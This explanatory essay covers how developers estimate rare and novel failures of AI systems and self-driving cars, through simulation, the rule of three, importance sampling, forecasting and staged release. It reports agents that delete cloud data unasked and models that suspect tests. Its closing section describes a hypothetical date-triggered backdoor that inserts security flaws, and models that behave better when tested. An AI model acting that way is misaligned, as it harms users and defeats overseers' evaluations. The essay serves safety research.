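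Later simulations came out slightly less convincing, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). If the judge recognizes some simulations with certainty and guesses on the rest, 42.6% means that it recognizes about 15% of the simulations. Both later tests used a newer model as the judge, so the simulator may not have become worse.

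A simulated response can also look realistic and still be wrong. Suppose an agent checks for a backup before deleting a folder, and the simulator reports one that never existed. The simulation will then count a harmful deletion as a careful one. Comparing simulated and real failure rates for the same model can reveal such errors if they are common. OpenAI found that the two sets of rates for GPT-5.4 agreed to roughly within the margin of error.

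OpenAI reports these forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports serious misbehavior in about 0.01% of simulated coding tasks for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor. Misbehavior counts as serious if a reasonable user would not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehavior than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation didn't have to predict everything that people would ask the new model to do.

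For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and flagged serious misbehavior in 34, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work by several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A model could also suspect a test without writing it down, so this check can't rule out that suspicion affected Astra's behavior.

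The sample includes only tasks whose files OpenAI could recover, so it may miss work that depended on unusual outside systems. All the tasks came from OpenAI employees, and the company treats the results as evidence about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for customers. A hospital or bank that gives the same agent access to its own software may put it in situations that no OpenAI engineer has created.

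## What novelty rates imply for testing before release

Before release, a developer usually has a set of tests that the system passed. If the system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. (The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20.) This result, known as the rule of three, means that after n tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

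Strict standards therefore require many tests. Russell Ong of iMerit, which labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew that carmakers have learned the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. By the rule of three, meeting a 99.9% standard takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and meeting a 99.997% standard takes 100,000.

The limit covers novel cases only if the tests are a random sample of later use, so that novel cases are about as common in the tests as they will be after release. If the developer wrote the tests from a list of known situations, the result limits only the failure rate on familiar cases (f₀ in the harm formula), not the rate on novel ones (f₁).

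### What test driving can establish

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied the rule to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Real fleets will have some deaths, and measuring their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before release.

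Driverless fleets have since grown much larger. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and at 4 million miles a week it would have passed 275 million in July. But these miles come from its driverless service, so they don't show that a company could have collected the evidence before release.

The page also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether any crashes were fatal. For the combined category, its figures imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be chance. For deaths alone, the fleet has driven only about 3% of the 8.8 billion miles, and at its current pace the rest would take about 41 years.

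Adding up miles also assumes that the cars and roads stay the same. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) objects that earlier experience may be invalidated by every change in the environment and every software update, which perhaps happens weekly. If only the latest week counted, Waymo would have 4 million miles, and a week without an injury would show only that the injury rate is below 75 per 100 million miles, close to the reported rate for human drivers (77). Discarding all earlier miles is probably too strict, since most of the software presumably stays the same from week to week, but the rule of three can't determine how many of those miles still count.

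Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* agrees that these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a safety claim that fails even when all past experience counts as evidence is certainly too optimistic.

### A billion uses a day

Chatbot developers can run far more tests than carmakers can, but chatbots also get far more use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times when a billion users are running agents.

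Suppose a developer runs a million randomly chosen tests and finds no failure. The true failure rate could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a system used a billion times a day. To be 95% confident of less than one failure a day on average, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure, or three days' worth of real use. A rate of 3,000 failures a day may be acceptable if the failures are wrong film dates, but not if they are working instructions for a poison.

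### The heavy-tail argument

Developers also fix the failures they count. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) calls this process "drive/fail/fix" and warns that it may never make a car acceptably safe if the distribution of surprises has a heavy tail.

Koopman argues this by comparing two worlds. In a scaled-down version of the comparison, a car in either world meets one dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles, and engineers fix each kind of surprise the first time they see it.

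| | World with 10 kinds | World with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind appears once per | 100,000 miles | 1 billion miles |
| Kinds found in a million test miles | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
| Share of the danger that remains | 0.005% | 99.9% |

The last row is the chance that a given kind of surprise hasn't yet appeared, which is e^−10 in the first world and e^−0.001 in the second. Halving the danger in the second world would take about 700 million miles of testing. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), presented at a NASA workshop, gives larger figures. If 100,000 kinds of surprise each appear once per 100 billion miles, a billion miles of testing finds 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

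A team can tell the two worlds apart by counting how often each kind of surprise repeats. The total number of surprises isn't enough, because it is about 100 per million miles in both worlds. In the first world, these are the same ten kinds, seen about ten times each, while in the second nearly all are kinds seen only once. From these counts, Good–Turing correctly estimates the rate of new kinds as practically zero in the first world and one per 10,000 miles in the second. But the team has to keep logging a kind after fixing it. Otherwise each kind appears in the log only once, and the first world also appears to have a heavy tail.

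Most real tails probably lie between these extremes. Under the heavy-tailed forecast for the log of 10,000 cases, a hundred times as much data cuts the missing mass from 1.2% to 0.056%. Fixing problems as they appear would help a great deal in that case, though each further improvement would take far more data than the last.

The comparison also treats all surprises as equally harmful. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of an insurer that prevents each type of fire after it happens. The insurer soon eliminates the once-a-year fires but does little about the once-a-century fires, which can cost more than all the others combined. If rare failures are also the worst, counting the kinds of failure a team has fixed overstates how much safer the system has become.

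Koopman asked in 2026 whether developers can catch enough edge cases, not necessarily all of them, to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks this is easily a decade away for robotaxis, if it is possible at all.

### Whether one fix covers many kinds

The usual reply to the heavy-tail argument is that AI systems generalize. A car that learns to avoid a mattress on the road may also avoid a sofa, even though engineers never made a fix for sofas. If each fix covers a family of 1,000 related kinds, the 100,000 kinds form 100 families, each of which turns up about once per million miles. After a million miles, about 37% of the danger remains, compared with 99.9% if each fix covers only one kind. If each fix covers 10,000 kinds, the second world becomes identical to the first. The heavy-tail argument therefore depends on how finely situations are divided, and for this argument, situations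 that a single fix covers should count as one kind.

The self-driving company Mobileye is trying to make each fix cover a whole class of failures. In *Driving the Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that simply adding data and computing power is too slow for rare, dangerous scenarios. Their AI tool, Meteor, identifies the class a failure belongs to, then finds or generates many variants so that engineers can address the variants together. The approach is promising if the class is defined correctly, but this description comes from the company itself.

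However, Koopman cites a *Wired* report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its school buses, and that the training didn't work. If training sometimes fails to fix failures in even the kind of situation it targets, a developer can't assume that it fixes them in a thousand related kinds.

A system may also handle novel cases without any fix. That makes f₁ small and dangerous surprises less frequent, but it doesn't necessarily make the tail lighter, because the kinds of cases the system can't handle may still be numerous and individually rare.

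### Evidence on conditional failure rates

Waymo's newer cities provide some evidence that its cars cope with unfamiliar places. Its crash rates and mileage imply about 18 injury crashes in 29.7 million miles in Austin and Atlanta, or 0.61 per million miles, compared with 0.68 in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Its injury crash rate was 84% lower than that of human drivers in Austin and 87% lower in Atlanta, slightly better than the 82% reduction overall.

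This limits the effect of novelty on the overall crash rate but barely constrains f₁, because most of what a car meets in a new city is familiar. If 1% of the driving there was novel and the cars crashed 20 times as often during it, the overall rate would rise by only 19%, which is less than the margin of error with 18 crashes.

An outside study is less clearly favorable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. The studies cover different amounts of driving and may count different crashes, so Austin could look good in one and poor in the other even if both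 are correct.

Image classifiers did much worse when measured directly. In the tests by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, the wildlife classifier's error rate was nearly eight times as high at new camera locations, and the polyp classifier's was two to five times as high on images from other hospitals. These were specialized classifiers, and a model trained on far more varied data might do better.

These results differ too much to give a general value of f₁, so each developer has to measure its own. One way is to remove every example of a known kind from the training data, retrain the system and test it on that kind. Repeating this for many kinds gives a range of values, which may be too optimistic because the kinds people can name are probably closer to the rest of the data than kinds nobody has thought of.

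### Oversampling rare cases

Random tests mostly repeat cases that a system handles easily. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds nothing happens, but near the edge of safe operation, abrupt braking by the car in front leads to a collision. Testers can run the dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur and then correct for it. This is called importance sampling, and it multiplies each failure by the weight

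w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of case x in normal use and q(x) is its probability in the tests.

Suppose the car in front brakes abruptly in one of 10,000 encounters and the system crashes in a tenth of those (invented figures). The crash rate is then 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random tests would probably contain no crash. If half of the tests involve abrupt braking, about 500 end in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000, so the estimated crash rate is (500 × 1/5,000)/10,000, which is the correct 1 in 100,000, with a typical error of about 4%. Random testing would need more than 50 million tests to be as precise.

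The method assumes that testers know how often each case occurs in normal use. If abrupt braking really happens once in 5,000 encounters, the estimate is half what it should be.

It also assumes that the tests include every type of failure often enough. Suppose another failure occurs in 1 of 100,000 real encounters but only 1 of 10 million tests. A set of 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be too low without any sign of a problem. If the failure appears once, its weight of 100 raises the estimated crash rate to about 1%, several hundred times the true rate.

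Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why this is so hard for driving. The curse of rarity is that most available data contain little information about the events that matter, so the amount of data needed grows dramatically as those events become rarer. Real traffic also involves many variables, and the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with their number. For example, if oversampling multiplies the average squared weight by 1.5 for each of 20 independent variables, the total factor is about 3,300. The 10,000 tests then provide roughly as much information as three ordinary ones. Liu and Feng say this is why most such methods for self-driving cars work only in simple scenarios.

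Rare failures are harder to fix as well as to measure. A neural network learns by averaging the corrections computed from its training examples. If only one moment of driving in a million contains useful information about crashes, the others add mostly noise. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng prove that averaging over all moments then gives at least a million times the variance of averaging over only the useful ones. The useful moments must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network also learns which actions prevent a crash.

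Simulation makes oversampling easy. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes tens of billions of simulated miles, in which other cars react to the Waymo car, as they can't in a replayed recording. Waymo says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road and that simulation reveals some before its cars meet them. But *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) points out that even a highly accurate simulator doesn't solve the problem of choosing which scenarios to simulate.

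One of these difficulties doesn't arise for language models, because developers can calculate exactly how probable a given reply is. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled replies from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, then reweighted the results to reflect the original's probabilities. They could estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful replies. The method requires the unsafe version to produce every type of harmful reply that the original might give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that gaps can make the estimate collapse, even when the unsafe model fails very often.

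In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) monitor replies as the model writes them and shift the sampling budget toward unfinished replies that seem headed for failure. This method doesn't need a second model, but it depends on failures giving some early sign in the model's internal activity.

All of these language-model methods measure how often a model replies badly to requests that testers supply, but not how often users will send kinds of requests that testers never considered.

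### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures across requests that testers haven't seen. For each test request, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance p that the model responds with a particular bad behavior. Even when every test reply looks safe, some requests come closer to causing a failure than others. The method uses these near misses as follows:

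1. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest scores.
3. Plot the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest p in a much larger number of requests.

This amounts to assuming that −log p for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a p of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 1 in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again at each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 requests has a p of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

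Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. The new method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

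Those tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for useful instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecast works only if the ten worst requests already belong to the extreme tail and are typical enough of it to make a line through ten points reliable. The test requests must also come from the same source as the later ones. If one request in 100,000 uses a trick unlike anything else, a sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the forecast doesn't account for it.

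Another problem is that a release may require longer forecasts than Jones and colleagues tested. They tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they measured, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses is a factor of a million. They expect the method to extend to such scales with only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody can check this before release. In one application, they found that overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

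### Release in stages

Since tests can't find every rare failure, part of the search has to happen after release. A developer can limit the harm by starting small. If M is the missing mass, a stage of N uses contains about N × M novel cases, of which a share f₁ fail. A developer willing to accept L such failures can therefore set

N = L/(M × f₁).

For the earlier log of 10,000 cases, if f₁ is 5% and the developer accepts six failures per stage, the first stage can have 10,000 uses. The size of later stages depends on the tail.

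| Total cases logged | Next stage, light tail | Next stage, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 million | 46,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically unlimited | 214,000 |

Under the light tail, the developer can soon release the system to everyone. Under the heavy tail, even after a million cases, the release can grow by only about a fifth before the next review. The developer should therefore recompute M after each stage rather than fix the whole schedule in advance. If f₁ is unknown, the cautious choice is to set it to 1, which makes each stage one-twentieth the size.

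For deciding when to release a car, *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often testers meet something missing from the system's requirements, separately from ordinary software bugs. If testers meet such surprises every hour, they will probably be about as frequent after release. A low rate is good evidence only if the team is actively looking for surprises, including odd behavior that did no harm.

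The formula for N gives an average, and actual losses can be much higher if novel cases arrive together. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) warns that edge cases may share a trigger such as weather, a date or a public event, so a defect can cause many losses before anyone can fix it. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, discussing San Francisco, notes that a blackout blocks a city when it strands hundreds of robotaxis but is only a nuisance when it strands a few dozen. Developers therefore also need to limit how many copies of a system can meet the same event. If even one instance of a harm is unacceptable, no stage is small enough unless M × f₁ is already tiny.

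### Fallbacks when the system is unsure

A fallback reduces f₁ by giving the system something safer to do than guess. A car can slow down, stop or ask a remote assistant, and a chatbot can decline to answer. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) points out that a car needs only a few seconds to reach the roadside or stop in its lane. The software for that short task can be much simpler than the software for normal driving, which makes it easier to test.

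The system must first recognize that it needs the fallback. If it recognizes a share d of the novel cases and the fallback always works, its failure rate on novel cases falls from f₁ to (1 − d) × f₁. If d is 40%, roughly the best average for confidence-based detectors on ImageNet, 60% of the original failures remain. Koopman adds that machine learning tends to be overconfident on novel cases.

A separate safety check can help in novel situations without detecting that they are novel. Waymo uses an independent layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block dangerous ones. This layer can stop the car from hitting an unfamiliar object, but only if the sensors detect it.

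Stopping as a fallback can also do harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites 74 incidents in which the San Francisco Fire Department reported that robotaxis had interfered with its work. Some cars stop to avoid a crash and then block emergency vehicles. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile network and cars became stranded on a street that had nothing to do with the event. Developers therefore have to test the fallback too, including with many cars stopping at once.

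### Monitoring after release

Stages and fallbacks both depend on someone noticing what went wrong. NIST's *New Report* (2026) summarizes AI 800-4, a document from the US standards agency based on three workshops and a literature review. AI 800-4 divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society on a large scale.

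A team could track novelty under the first category, since it has no category of its own, and a count of new kinds of situation would help to explain why a system is getting worse. The barriers NIST lists for practitioners include detecting such declines and drift, logs scattered across different systems, and the difficulty of expanding human review as fast as products spread. NIST also found no trusted standards for monitoring methods and few established ways to share information about incidents.

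Outsiders often can't calculate a rate because they don't know how much a system has been used. According to IIHS, the United States has no national requirement for companies to report how far their automated vehicles drive, and companies other than Waymo publish very limited mileage figures or none. A regulator who knows of ten failures but not the mileage can't tell whether a stage went well.

### Adversaries and hidden triggers

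These estimates all assume that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards might turn up only once in a billion ordinary messages, but after an attacker posts it online, the failure rate depends on how many people want to use it.

For attacks, it is more useful to measure how much effort a skilled person needs to find a working prompt. Jones and colleagues studied only adversaries who don't adapt to the model's answers, so their forecasts don't measure that effort. Developers can also search for attacks with optimization programs, but Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, or miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

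A model that behaves differently when it sees a rare cue causes a similar problem without any attacker. For example, a coding agent might work normally until the date in its files reaches January 1, 2028, and then start inserting security flaws. A million tests in 2027 would all succeed, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in a million, but on that date the rate could jump to 100%. Good–Turing wouldn't help, because a new date looks like a familiar kind of input. The method that Jones and colleagues use wouldn't help either, because it extrapolates from near misses, and there would be none before the cue appears.

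The cue could also be the test itself. If a model can recognize tests and behaves better in them, more tests of the same type only make the wrong estimate more precise. Replaying real conversations makes tests harder to recognize, but the model may still detect some other difference. Developers can instead vary suspected cues, such as the date, or examine the model's internals for signs of the behavior. NIST describes methods for detecting deceptive behavior as underexplored.
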